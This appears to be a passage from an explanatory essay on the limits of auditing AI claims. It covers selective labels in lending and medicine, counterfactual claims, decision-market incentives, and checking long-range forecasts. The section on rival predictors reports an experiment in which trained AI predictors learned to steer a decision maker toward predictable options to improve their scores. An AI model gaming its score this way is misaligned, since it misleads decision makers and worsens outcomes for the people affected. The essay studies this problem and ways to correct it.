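Positivity fails because some defendants look so dangerous that every judge detains them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the assumption is rarely reasonable because such obvious cases never enter the data.

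The two assumptions are also hard to satisfy together. If a lender applies a fixed rule to the file, outcomes are missing at random, because refusals depend only on what is in the file. But the same rule gives everyone below the cutoff no chance of a loan, so positivity fails. Loan officers who use discretion may give more kinds of applicant some chance, but partly because they consider facts that nobody writes down, so outcomes may no longer be missing at random. A lender could satisfy both assumptions by approving some applicants at random, but it would then make some loans it expects to lose money on.

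Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random. Kozodoi and colleagues report that 66% of these loans went bad, compared with 39% of those approved in the normal way. They then tested several ways of estimating how well a credit-scoring model would do on the random group without using that group's outcomes. One measure was the AUC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer (0.5 is guessing). Using only the normally approved applicants gave AUC estimates that were typically off by 0.12. Reweighting did no better, at 0.13. Monedo's normal approval process was fully automated, so its outcomes may have been close to missing at random, but reweighting cannot supply outcomes for kinds of applicant that the process never accepted.

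The most accurate method was off by only 0.01. It filled in the missing outcomes at random, using an earlier scoring model's probabilities of default, and averaged the results over many repetitions. Its accuracy depended on those probabilities being roughly right for rejected applicants, and the researchers could confirm that the method worked only because they had the random loans.

Whether selective labels spoil an audit also depends on how the system's decisions differ from those of the people who produced the record. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls working with a small-loans company as a graduate student. When the AI system would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the repayment data showed which decision was right. When it would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, there were no repayment data.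 The width of the resulting bounds on the system's performance is proportional to the share of applicants whom the officers refused but the system would have approved. D'Amour also describes how Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow these bounds by combining data from a randomised trial of two human-run decision processes, such as two groups of loan officers who follow different rules.

*The Selective Labels Problem* uses the same asymmetry in a method called contraction. The method starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, and has the algorithm detain the riskiest of them until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. If the judges receive similar cases, researchers can compare the defendants the algorithm still releases with those the stricter judge released. The method cannot evaluate an algorithm that would release people whom even the lenient judges detained.

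### When the recorded cases point the wrong way

In the examples so far, the recorded cases have been too favourable or too few. A system trained on recorded cases can also learn the opposite of the truth about the unrecorded ones. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found this in models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs) for signs of a sudden blockage in the blood supply to the heart. Doctors can confirm the condition only by an invasive test, so the record contains a diagnosis only for patients they chose to test.

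Some forms of the condition don't show on an ECG. Suppose 10% of patients with a normal ECG have one of these forms, and that doctors, going by symptoms and blood tests, send 90% of these patients for the invasive test but only 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 patients with a normal ECG, 90 sick and 45 healthy ones get the invasive test. Two thirds of the tested patients are sick, compared with about 1% of the untested (10 out of 865). A model trained only on the ECGs and the test results will treat a normal ECG as a sign of high risk.

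Schubert and colleagues trained three models on patients who had the invasive test, to predict who would have a stent or bypass operation afterward. Among tested patients, the models had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77. Among untested patients, their AUCs for predicting a serious cardiac event within 30 days were 0.38 to 0.48, which is worse than guessing.

The second figure calls for some caution because a cardiac event is only a proxy for a missed diagnosis. Many missed cases don't lead to a cardiac event, and some events have other causes. But the imperfect proxy is unlikely to explain the whole reversal. Models trained on forms of the condition that show on an ECG scored 0.68 to 0.71 on untested patients, while a model trained on unstable angina, which often doesn't show, scored 0.31.

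Their simulation bears more directly on OI. They calculated the exact probability of disease among tested patients for each ECG reading, instead of training a model. A predictor that reports these probabilities passes against every distinguisher that sees only the ECG readings and outcomes of tested patients, because its probabilities are the true ones for that population. Yet its ranking of untested patients became less accurate as testing became more selective. So a predictor can have a perfect result on the recorded cases and still give misleading predictions about the rest.

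An audit of an AI system's claims could have the same problem if it relied on users to report errors. Users report the errors they notice, and they are least likely to notice errors on subjects they know least about.

### Why differential privacy doesn't have this problem

It may seem odd that a mathematical guarantee about an algorithm depends on what is in the record, since differential privacy, another guarantee based on indistinguishability, does not. An algorithm is differentially private if changing or removing any one person's data barely changes the probabilities of its possible outputs.

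Suppose a survey program reports a person's yes/no answer correctly with 52% probability and reverses it otherwise. If the person's answer changes from no to yes, the probability that the program reports "yes" rises from 48% to 52%. Anyone can work this out from the code without surveying people or knowing whether they answered truthfully. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes privacy in this sense as a property of the algorithm, not of the dataset. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) presents SampCert, which uses the proof checker Lean to verify such guarantees.

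A proof about an algorithm is enough to establish differential privacy, which compares two outputs of that same algorithm. OI compares an algorithm with the world, so establishing it also requires observations of the world or assumptions about Nature.

### How an outcome can be missing

The two-worlds argument doesn't depend on why an outcome is missing, but the reason affects what an auditor can do about it. Outcomes go missing for five main reasons, and more than one can apply to the same claim.

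- *The outcome never occurs.* A refused applicant has no loan to repay. In situations like this, as Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, explain, the outcome that occurs depends on the action somebody takes, so the outcomes of all the other actions stay hypothetical.
- *The outcome occurs too late.* A forecast for the year 2100 will eventually have an outcome, but someone who has to act on it now has an empty record.
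- *The outcome occurs, but nobody sees it.* An untested patient either has a blocked artery or doesn't. A test on the day would have shown which, so here the auditor can sometimes fill the gap by paying for more tests.
- *Somebody records the outcome wrongly.* The record then looks complete. If up to 5% of the auditor's 600 checks could be mistaken, the number of true claims among them could be anything from 390 to 450, and the range for all 1,000 widens to between 39% and 85%. Nor can the auditor usually detect the mistakes from the record. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* notes that if a disease appears more common in one group of patients, observational data alone cannot show whether the group is sicker or the diagnoses are biased.
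- *The fact lies inside the system.* If an AI system states that it is unsure of an answer, or explains how it arrived at one, the claim concerns its own internal workings. The auditor may have every number in the system on file and still not know which of them would make the claim true.

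## Why can't it check claims about what would have happened?

A patient takes a drug and dies, and an AI system reports that he would have survived without it. This is a *counterfactual claim*, a claim about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. An auditor can confirm that the patient took the drug and died, but nobody could have recorded how he fared without it, because that never happened.

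### Potential outcomes

Statisticians analyse such claims by assigning each patient two *potential outcomes*, $Y(1)$ if he takes the drug and $Y(0)$ if he doesn't, with 1 for survival and 0 for death. The drug's effect on him is $Y(1)-Y(0)$, which is 1 if the drug saves him, −1 if it kills him, and 0 if it makes no difference. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland (1986) named this the *fundamental problem of causal inference* in *Statistics and Causal Inference*.

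Holland describes two ways around the problem. The first is to assume that conditions stay the same. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on concludes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a moment earlier. That conclusion would be unsafe if the light had been flickering on its own. Scientists make the same assumption when they use familiar laboratory equipment, and Holland stresses that they can never be completely certain of it. An AI system is a favourable case because someone can run it again with one input changed, whereas a doctor can't return a dead patient to his earlier condition and withhold the drug.

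The other way is to give up on the individual and estimate an average over a population:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0)]=\mathbb{E}[Y(1)]-\mathbb{E}[Y(0)].$$

The left side requires both outcomes for every patient, while the right side requires only two averages, which can come from different patients. A randomized trial assigns the drug at random, so the treated and untreated groups differ only by chance before treatment. The survival rate in each group then estimates what the rate would have been if everyone had been treated the way that group was.

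If each file includes the treatment the patient received, an OI distinguisher can check the predicted survival rates for treated and untreated patients in every group it can identify. But those rates don't determine what would have happened to a particular patient.

### Two worlds with the same trial

Suppose a very large trial finds that half the patients survive in each arm. At least two different worlds could have produced this result.

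| World | Share of patients | If treated | If untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Half | Survive | Survive |
| No effect | Half | Die | Die |
| Opposite effects | Half | Survive | Die |
| Opposite effects | Half | Die | Survive |

The drug does nothing for anyone in the no-effect world, while in the opposite-effects world it saves half the patients and kills the other half. The trial data have the same distribution in both worlds as long as the files don't show which patients the drug would save and which it would kill.

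In the no-effect world, a treated patient who died would have died anyway, so the probability that he would have survived untreated is 0. In the opposite-effects world, the drug killed him, so that probability is 1. An AI system that blames the drug for every such death is always wrong in the no-effect world and always right in the opposite-effects world. Since an audit would have the same data in both, it would be equally likely to pass the system in either. Reporting 50% doesn't help, because that is 50 points off in both worlds.

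Other trial results can be more informative. Let $p_1$ be the survival rate with the drug, $p_0$ the rate without it, and $q$ the share of treated patients who died but would have survived untreated, out of all treated patients who died. Then

$$\max\Big(0,\frac{p_0-p_1}{1-p_1}\Big)\;\le\; q\;\le\;\min\Big(1,\frac{p_0}{1-p_1}\Big).$$

The patients whom the drug would kill are those who would survive untreated but die if treated, so their share of the population can't exceed $p_0$ or $1-p_1$. It also can't be less than $p_0-p_1$, since that is how much survival would fall if everyone were treated. Dividing these limits by $1-p_1$, the share who die if treated, gives the bounds.

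Here $q$ is the fraction of treated patients who died that would have lived without the drug. If 50% of patients survive with the drug and 50% survive without it, $q$ could be anywhere from 0 to 1. If 60% survive with it and 90% without it, $q$ is at least 0.75. If 60% survive with it and only 10% without it, $q$ is at most 0.25. An extra assumption can narrow the range to a single value. For example, if the drug never saves anyone, $q$ equals the lower limit. A trial could refute that assumption by finding that treated patients survive more often than untreated ones, but it can't confirm it.

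More informative files also help. If a blood marker separated the two kinds of patient in the opposite-effects world, a trial would show that the drug saves everyone with the marker and kills everyone without it, so the two worlds would no longer look alike. An imperfect marker helps less. Suppose 80% of patients with the marker survive if treated and 20% if untreated, and the rates are reversed for patients without it. The chance that a treated patient who died would have survived untreated could then be anywhere from 75% to 100% if they lacked the marker, but still anywhere from 0% to 100% if they had it.

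### The causal hierarchy

The drug example is a case of a general theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020). The paper represents the world by a *structural causal model*, which has a rule for computing each variable from other variables and background factors, and a probability distribution over those background factors.

Both drug worlds are easy to write in this form. Let $x$ be 1 if the patient takes the drug and 0 if he doesn't. Let $u$ be a fair coin toss, 1 or 0, that stands for everything about the patient that the file leaves out. The rule for survival $y$ is

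- in the no-effect world, $y=u$;
- in the opposite-effects world, $y=u$ if $x=1$, and $y=1-u$ if $x=0$.

Under either rule, half the patients survive whether or not they take the drug. If a treated patient died, his $u$ must be 0 under both rules. To find out what would have happened without the drug, we keep $u$ at 0 and change $x$ to 0. The no-effect rule gives $y=0$, so he still dies, while the opposite-effects rule gives $y=1$, so he lives.

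The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. The first is association, such as what we can infer about a disease from a symptom. The second is intervention, such as whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. The third is the counterfactual, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped the headache. A randomized trial provides data about interventions, but the claim about the dead patient is counterfactual.

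The *causal hierarchy theorem* of Bareinboim and colleagues implies that, for almost every structural causal model, even complete data at one level can't answer every question at a higher level. ("Almost every" means that exceptions can exist but have probability zero.) Trial data can still answer some counterfactual questions. For instance, if every untreated patient survives, a treated patient who died would have survived untreated. But in general, trial data don't support counterfactual conclusions without assumptions about the rules that produce the outcomes.

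Sometimes people know those rules well. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that researchers in Newtonian physics and some of molecular biology can calculate what would have happened from the mechanisms. An AI system's claim that a ball would have missed the window if someone had thrown it more gently is much better supported than a claim that a patient would have survived.

Simulating the patient in detail still requires assumptions. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) proposes building a computer model of each patient, possibly with a language model, and running it both with and without the treatment. Researchers can compare the run that matches the patient's actual treatment with what happened to the patient. If that run is accurate, the other becomes more credible, assuming the model is about equally good at simulating the patient with and without the treatment.

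A trial can test that last condition for average effects, but not for the share of patients the treatment helps or harms. Such a simulator uses a random number for whatever it doesn't know about the patient, and uses the same number in both runs. The two rules for $y$ above are such simulators, and both reproduce the trial perfectly, yet they give different answers for every treated patient who died. Laudy concludes that the link between a person's two potential outcomes is always an assumption, although researchers can report how much their conclusions depend on it.

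### Should we drop such claims?

Some statisticians doubt that claims at the counterfactual level are meaningful. Bareinboim and colleagues cite the example of Philip Dawid, who argued in 2000 that counterfactuals aren't needed to work out the likely effects of an action. A doctor deciding how to treat the next patient needs only the survival rates with and without the drug, and these are 50% in both worlds. Dawid recommended leaving out assumptions about how the two potential outcomes are linked, because they can't improve the decision and no data can test them, yet they can change an analysis's conclusions.

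Dawid treated questions about the causes of a particular event differently. Asking whether the drug killed this patient requires a counterfactual, but he held that the answer may stay ambiguous even with unlimited data.

For AI systems, his argument suggests that they should report the survival rates under each treatment and not say what would have happened to an individual. This would rule out some answers that people need. A court may have to decide whether a patient would have died anyway, and an accident investigator may ask whether a different decision would have prevented the accident. The bounds sometimes allow a useful answer, such as "at least 75% likely".

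The difference between the two worlds can also matter for future patients. In the opposite-effects world, it would be worth spending a lot to find the blood marker, because doctors could then treat only the patients who benefit and save everyone. In the no-effect world, no marker could make the drug useful. Dawid could reply that once researchers find the marker, the claim becomes one about average effects in two groups, which a trial can test. But researchers have to decide whether to look for the marker before that trial is possible, and their decision depends partly on which world they think they are in.

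### Advice about options nobody takes

People also ask for advice before they act, and that advice involves claims about the effects of interventions. A trial could check these claims, but someone making a single decision sees only the outcome of the option they choose.

Suppose a hospital asks an adviser how likely each of two treatments is to succeed. It will use the treatment with the higher forecast and pay her more the lower her Brier score is for that treatment. She believes that surgery has a 60% chance of success and a drug has a 10% chance.

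If she reports both honestly, the hospital operates, and her expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If she instead gives surgery a 5% chance, the hospital uses the drug, and her expected score improves to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The false 5% is never tested because nobody operates. She gains by talking the hospital out of the better treatment because the outcome of surgery is harder to predict.

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which traders forecast the result of each option, the decision maker chooses one, and the market cancels all trades on the others. Othman and Sandholm later showed that traders in such a market can profit from lying. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. Each trader earns the amount by which her forecast improves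 on the previous one. The current forecasts are a two-thirds chance that solar will make a profit and a two-fifths chance that wind will. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third.

If she says so, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing, because she didn't change the wind forecast. But if she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which she considers the worse project, and she earns a reward for correcting the solar forecast.

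### Choosing at random

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, prove that a decision market can strictly reward honesty only if every option has some chance of selection. The argument resembles the one about the two drug worlds. Suppose the hospital is certain not to operate. One adviser believes that surgery has a 60% chance of success and another believes 20%, but they agree about the drug. Any given report earns both of them the same expected score, so whatever report is best for one is best for the other. It can't be honest for both. (When there is only one adviser, rare exceptions are possible.)

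Random selection solves the problem if the decision maker also divides each score by the probability of the option selected, which is the same reweighting that corrects for uneven checking. Suppose the hospital uses the treatment with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. An honest adviser then has an expected penalty of

$$0.95\times\frac{0.24}{0.95}+0.05\times\frac{0.09}{0.05}=0.33.$$

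If she gives surgery a 5% chance, her expected Brier score for surgery rises to 0.5425, and her total penalty rises to 0.6325. The probabilities cancel, so she can't improve her score by influencing the choice. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If any question might be marked, and the marks for rarely chosen questions count for more, students have no reason to neglect any question.

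To get this honesty, the hospital gives five patients in every hundred a drug that it expects to fail nine times out of ten, which means 2.5 fewer successes per hundred patients on average. It could lower the chance of using the worse drug to one in a thousand, but then it would have to multiply the score by a thousand whenever it used that drug. Chen and colleagues show that the decision maker's largest possible loss grows without limit as this chance approaches zero.

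Hudson (2024) adds in *Joint Scoring Rules* that people often can't commit to taking a terrible option at random, and that an AI system would need more and more training data as the probabilities shrank. Even when random selection works, it only gives the adviser a reason to report her real forecasts, and doesn't show how this patient would have done under the other treatment.

### Paying for good results

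A decision maker who wants to follow the best advice every time can pay for results instead. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* studies an adviser who recommends one option and forecasts its outcome. If her pay depends on the forecast's accuracy, she has a reason to recommend a predictable option. In the paper's example, which uses a version of the Brier score where higher is better, she earns 1 for recommending a bad option with a certain outcome, but only $1/m$ for recommending the best option, which has $m$ equally likely outcomes.

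Their solution is to give her a share of the result, like a share in a company, so that she wants the best option chosen. The decision maker can also offer her more shares at a range of prices. The number she buys shows how valuable she expects the result to be.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from the recommendation itself, the recommended option's expected value is the only information about its outcome that the decision maker can give the adviser a strict incentive to report honestly. Suppose a hospital values full recovery at 1, survival with a disability at 0.5 and death at 0. The adviser believes that the treatment she recommends is equally likely to lead to full recovery or death. She loses nothing by instead reporting a 25% chance of recovery, a 50% chance of disability and a 25% chance of death, because the expected value is 0.5 either way. A patient might well choose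 differently depending on which forecast was true.

The hospital also has to assign a numerical value to every outcome before it can pay her. Hudson considers this a serious obstacle to using the method with AI advisers, because people find it hard to specify everything they value.

### Rival predictors

Hudson instead proposes making two or more predictors compete. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores add up to zero. For each option, the decision maker believes the most favourable forecast, then takes the option that looks best.

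Suppose the hospital has two advisers who both know the true chances, 60% for surgery and 10% for the drug. If both are honest, the hospital operates and their scores cancel out. If both give surgery a 5% chance, the hospital uses the drug and their scores still cancel out, so neither gains from the drug being easier to predict. But either adviser can then do better by switching to the honest 60%. The hospital then operates, and that adviser's expected Brier score is 0.24 against the other's 0.5425, a lead of about 0.30.

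Hudson proves that whenever no predictor can gain by changing its forecasts while the others keep theirs, the decision maker takes the best option and every predictor is honest about that option. Predictors can't gain by lying about the other options, but they may not gain by being honest about them either. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all options, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this.

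The main proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. If two AI advisers learned from the same poor data and both sincerely believed that surgery had a 5% chance of success, the hospital would never operate, so it wouldn't discover the mistake.

So far the experimental evidence comes from a toy environment with eight options and eight outcomes. Hudson trained predictors there so that they could learn to influence the decision maker's choice. Without competition, they became very accurate about the options the decision maker chose, partly by steering the choice toward predictable ones. Their accuracy across all options rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy and results both kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced steering in predictors that had already learned to do it.

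### Checking predicted treatment effects

Medical researchers increasingly use models that predict how much a treatment will help a particular patient. In *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects*, Sadatsafavi, Hoogland and colleagues (2026) developed a way to test such predictions with data from a randomized trial. They call a model moderately calibrated if, among patients with the same predicted benefit, the average benefit equals the prediction. For example, if the model predicts that a drug will lower certain patients' risk of death by 10 percentage points, a trial result would match the prediction if 30% of such patients died in the group without the drug and 20% died in the group that received it.

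In practice, hardly any two patients have the same predicted benefit, so the researchers order them from smallest predicted benefit to largest. At each patient, they estimate the total benefit so far from the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated patients, and compare it with the total the model predicted. If the model is calibrated, the gap varies randomly around zero. A steady drift or a large bulge suggests that the model is not calibrated. In simulations, the tests wrongly rejected about 5% of calibrated models, as intended.

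The method relies on randomization, and on every patient having some chance of each treatment. It also assumes that the treatment is well defined and that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. One version needs accurate predictions of each patient's risk without treatment, and rejects too many good models when those predictions are wrong. A second version avoids this requirement, but the mathematical theory doesn't fully support it, so the evidence for it comes mostly from simulations.

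Passing this test is weak evidence that a model's predictions about individuals are correct. A model that predicts no benefit for anyone is calibrated in both drug worlds, but it is wrong about every patient in the opposite-effects world.

When there is no trial, researchers sometimes compare patients' outcomes under a new treatment with a model's predictions of their outcomes under the old one. Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*, using synthetic data on radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. They fitted a model to 750 patients who received conventional photon therapy and applied it to 93 later patients who received proton therapy. Six months later, 25% of the proton therapy patients had difficulty swallowing, while the model predicted that 47% of them would have had difficulty under photon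 therapy. The estimated benefit was therefore 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13 to 31).

This estimate depends on five conditions:

- *Transportability:* patients with the same recorded characteristics would have had the same risk under photon therapy in both periods.
- *Ignorability:* once the model has taken those characteristics into account, the choice of who got proton therapy carries no further information about how they would have done with photons.
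- *Consistency:* each treatment means the same thing for everyone who receives it.
- *Positivity:* the earlier data include patients like those who later received proton therapy.
- *Correct specification:* the model has the right mathematical form.

Meijerink and colleagues say that these conditions are largely untestable, though checking the model on related groups of patients can make them more plausible. One likely way for them to fail is that doctors became better at planning photon therapy over the years. The model would then overestimate how many patients would have had difficulty swallowing with photons, which would make proton therapy look better than it is.

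*Synthetic Counterfactual Labels for Efficient Conformal Counterfactual Inference* (Farzaneh, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) comes closest to a guarantee about individuals. Its method gives a range for what one person's outcome would have been under the other treatment, which contains the true value with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It builds on an earlier method that starts with a model's predicted range and checks how often that range misses the outcomes of people who did receive the other treatment, weighted to represent the whole population. The earlier method then widens the range until it misses rarely enough. If few people received that treatment, Farzaneh and colleagues add outcomes generated by another model and use the real outcomes to correct that model's bias.

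The guarantee holds even if the prediction models are poor, although the ranges may then be too wide to be useful. However, the file must contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Each person must also have had some chance of receiving either treatment, and the researchers must know those chances.

Even then, the 90% is an average over people. Suppose a drug affects nobody, and 90% of patients survive with or without it. The claim "this patient would have survived without the drug" is true of 90% of the treated patients, so it meets the target. But it is false of every treated patient who died, and those are the patients people are most likely to ask about.

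## Why can't it check long-range forecasts in time?

If an AI system tells a coastal town that its sea wall has a 70% chance of lasting until 2075, people in 2075 will be able to see whether the wall is standing. But the town has to decide now whether to replace it, long before an auditor can check the forecast.

Some long-range forecasts remain hard to check even after their dates have passed. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, reviewed old long-range forecasts and found that many were too imprecise to score. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if the necessary data are private or untrustworthy.

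### How many outcomes a test needs

A single outcome says little about a 70% forecast, which allows for either result. To learn how often the system's 70% forecasts come true, an auditor has to collect many of them. If the true rate is 70% and the $n$ cases are independent, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{n}}.$$

Reducing this to ten percentage points takes about 81 resolved cases, and reducing it to one point takes about 8,070. A system that forecasts the next day's weather every day could supply 81 cases in three months, but if it made 81 fifty-year forecasts today, none could be checked for fifty years.

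Those cases are also unlikely to be independent, because the same wars, recessions and inventions affect forecasts about the same decades. If every pair of outcomes has correlation $\rho$, then $n$ of them carry as much information about the average as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 81 cases are equivalent to only nine independent ones, and the margin of error grows to 30 points. Adding more forecasts hardly helps, because the equivalent number never exceeds $1/\rho$, which here is ten.

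Correlation between questions can also give the wrong forecaster the best score. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine someone in 2023 forecasting American politics in 2025, with the presidential election a toss-up. A careful forecaster averages over both results, but one who treats a particular candidate's victory as certain has an even chance of scoring very well on many questions. If researchers compare many such systems, the one with the highest score probably guessed the election result correctly.

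Checking forecasts of rare events takes far more data. Suppose a developer says that its system has at most a 0.1% chance per year of causing a disaster. If the yearly risk were exactly 0.1%, the chance of $n$ years without a disaster would be $0.999^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about 3,000. An auditor therefore needs about 3,000 independent system-years without a disaster to rule out a higher risk with 95% confidence. If one disaster occurs, the requirement rises to about 4,700. Ten years without a disaster from a single system rule out only yearly risks above 26% at the same confidence level.

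A thousand systems could supply 3,000 system-years of evidence in three years, but only if they failed independently. Copies of one model share its flaws, so the same unusual input could make them all fail on the same day.

### Decades of forecasts by people

An auditor who can't wait for the outcomes of long-range forecasts might test a system on questions that resolve within weeks, and trust its long-range forecasts if it does well. But testing whether skill carries over from short-range to long-range questions requires long-range forecasts that are old enough to score, and there are few of them.

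*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made decades earlier. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same for a similar list and also answered 40 questions about secessions and border changes. The last of these forecasts became scorable in 2022. The researchers compared specialists in each subject with well-educated generalists, and with a rule whose forecast was always the actual frequency of such events over the period. That rule has an unfair advantage, because nobody in 1997 could have known those frequencies.

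| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: actual frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: actual frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

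The nuclear specialists did well even when forecasting 25 years ahead. They gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons in that time and 9% to those that didn't, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists had no advantage in forecasts about borders, where errors grew with the length of the forecast two and a half times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons.

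So some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but it is hard to tell from so little data how far this ability extends. The nuclear questions depended on three events, the tests by India and Pakistan in 1998 and by North Korea in 2006, and Pakistan's tests were a response to India's. Tetlock and colleagues chose variables that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the result as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

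Their question about nuclear war shows that a single event can decide which group of forecasters scores better. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, and the generalists put it at 18%. No such attack came, so the specialists scored better. If one had come in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average score of 0.85 against the generalists' 0.73. The actual outcome also doesn't reveal how high the risk was. As the researchers point out, the yearly chance could have been 5%, or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the world would still have had a 28% chance of getting through the 25 years without an attack.

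The specialists' better record doesn't show whether the longer forecasts are right either. They put the chance of a nuclear attack within a century at 40% and the generalists put it at 42%, so it makes little difference which group we trust.

### The existential-risk tournament

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month contest that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 to compare short-range accuracy with views about the distant future. The participants were 80 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range questions, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts, some of them out to 2100, and tried to persuade one another.

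By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups easily beat members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue.

The participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. Accurate and inaccurate forecasters gave much the same range of answers about the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. If the most accurate forecasters had mostly agreed, an outsider would have had some reason to adopt their figure. As a result, we can't yet use the tournament's track records to decide whose long-range forecasts to believe. The results don't prove that short-range skill is useless at long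 range, because the outcomes for 2100 are unknown and 38 questions from the same three years are a small sample.

### How good are AI forecasters?

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within weeks or months. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test of 1,000 regularly updated questions about future events, and expert forecasters then beat every language model. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets.

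Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) objects that the market questions come with the current market price. Of the forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than that price, and none clearly beat it.

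A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the first objection, because people and AI systems compete in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is well within chance variation (p = 0.935). The four best individual forecasters were still human. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points.

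All this evidence covers short horizons. A system enters ForecastBench's preliminary ranking about ten days after it submits its forecasts, and the main ranking after 50 days. A 25-year horizon is about 180 times as long as those 50 days.

Skill doesn't automatically carry over to other kinds of question either. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says researchers still need to learn how AI forecasters' success declines outside traditional questions. About a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional forecasts. The best human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it then solved one.

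### Testing on the past

Researchers can get outcomes sooner by *backtesting*, or asking a system about past events while trying to restrict it to what people knew beforehand. If this worked perfectly, an auditor could limit a system to 2001 knowledge, ask for 25-year forecasts and score them immediately. But Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the answers can leak to the system.

The choice of questions for a backtest can reveal their answers. Suppose someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher used the question in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the researcher could only have a definite answer in 2025 if it was no. A system that knows the date of the test can work this out without knowing anything about her health. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and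 at least 10% in another. They recommend using only questions that could already be checked whatever the answer turned out to be. For 25-year forecasts, this means leaving out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if the event has already occurred.

Search engines leak answers too. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese peace group Nihon Hidankyo and restricted the results to dates before October 2024, they found a page dated January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. A subtler leak appeared in a search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018. The results gave prominence to the city's virology institute, probably because the search engine's current ranking reflects later events.

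Even without a search engine, a model may have learned the answer in training. Developers publish a cutoff date for a model's training data, but they don't guarantee that the data contains nothing later. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, reported no knowledge of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When a prompt from Paleka and colleagues gave its cutoff as November, it produced the correct date of the meeting, 15 November. They add that this may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were discussing a possible visit.

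Small leaks matter when forecasters' scores are close. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that scored 0.108 in a backtest, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster, but its developers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. They also tested it on 64 live markets, which they considered too few to show a statistically significant difference from the market consensus.

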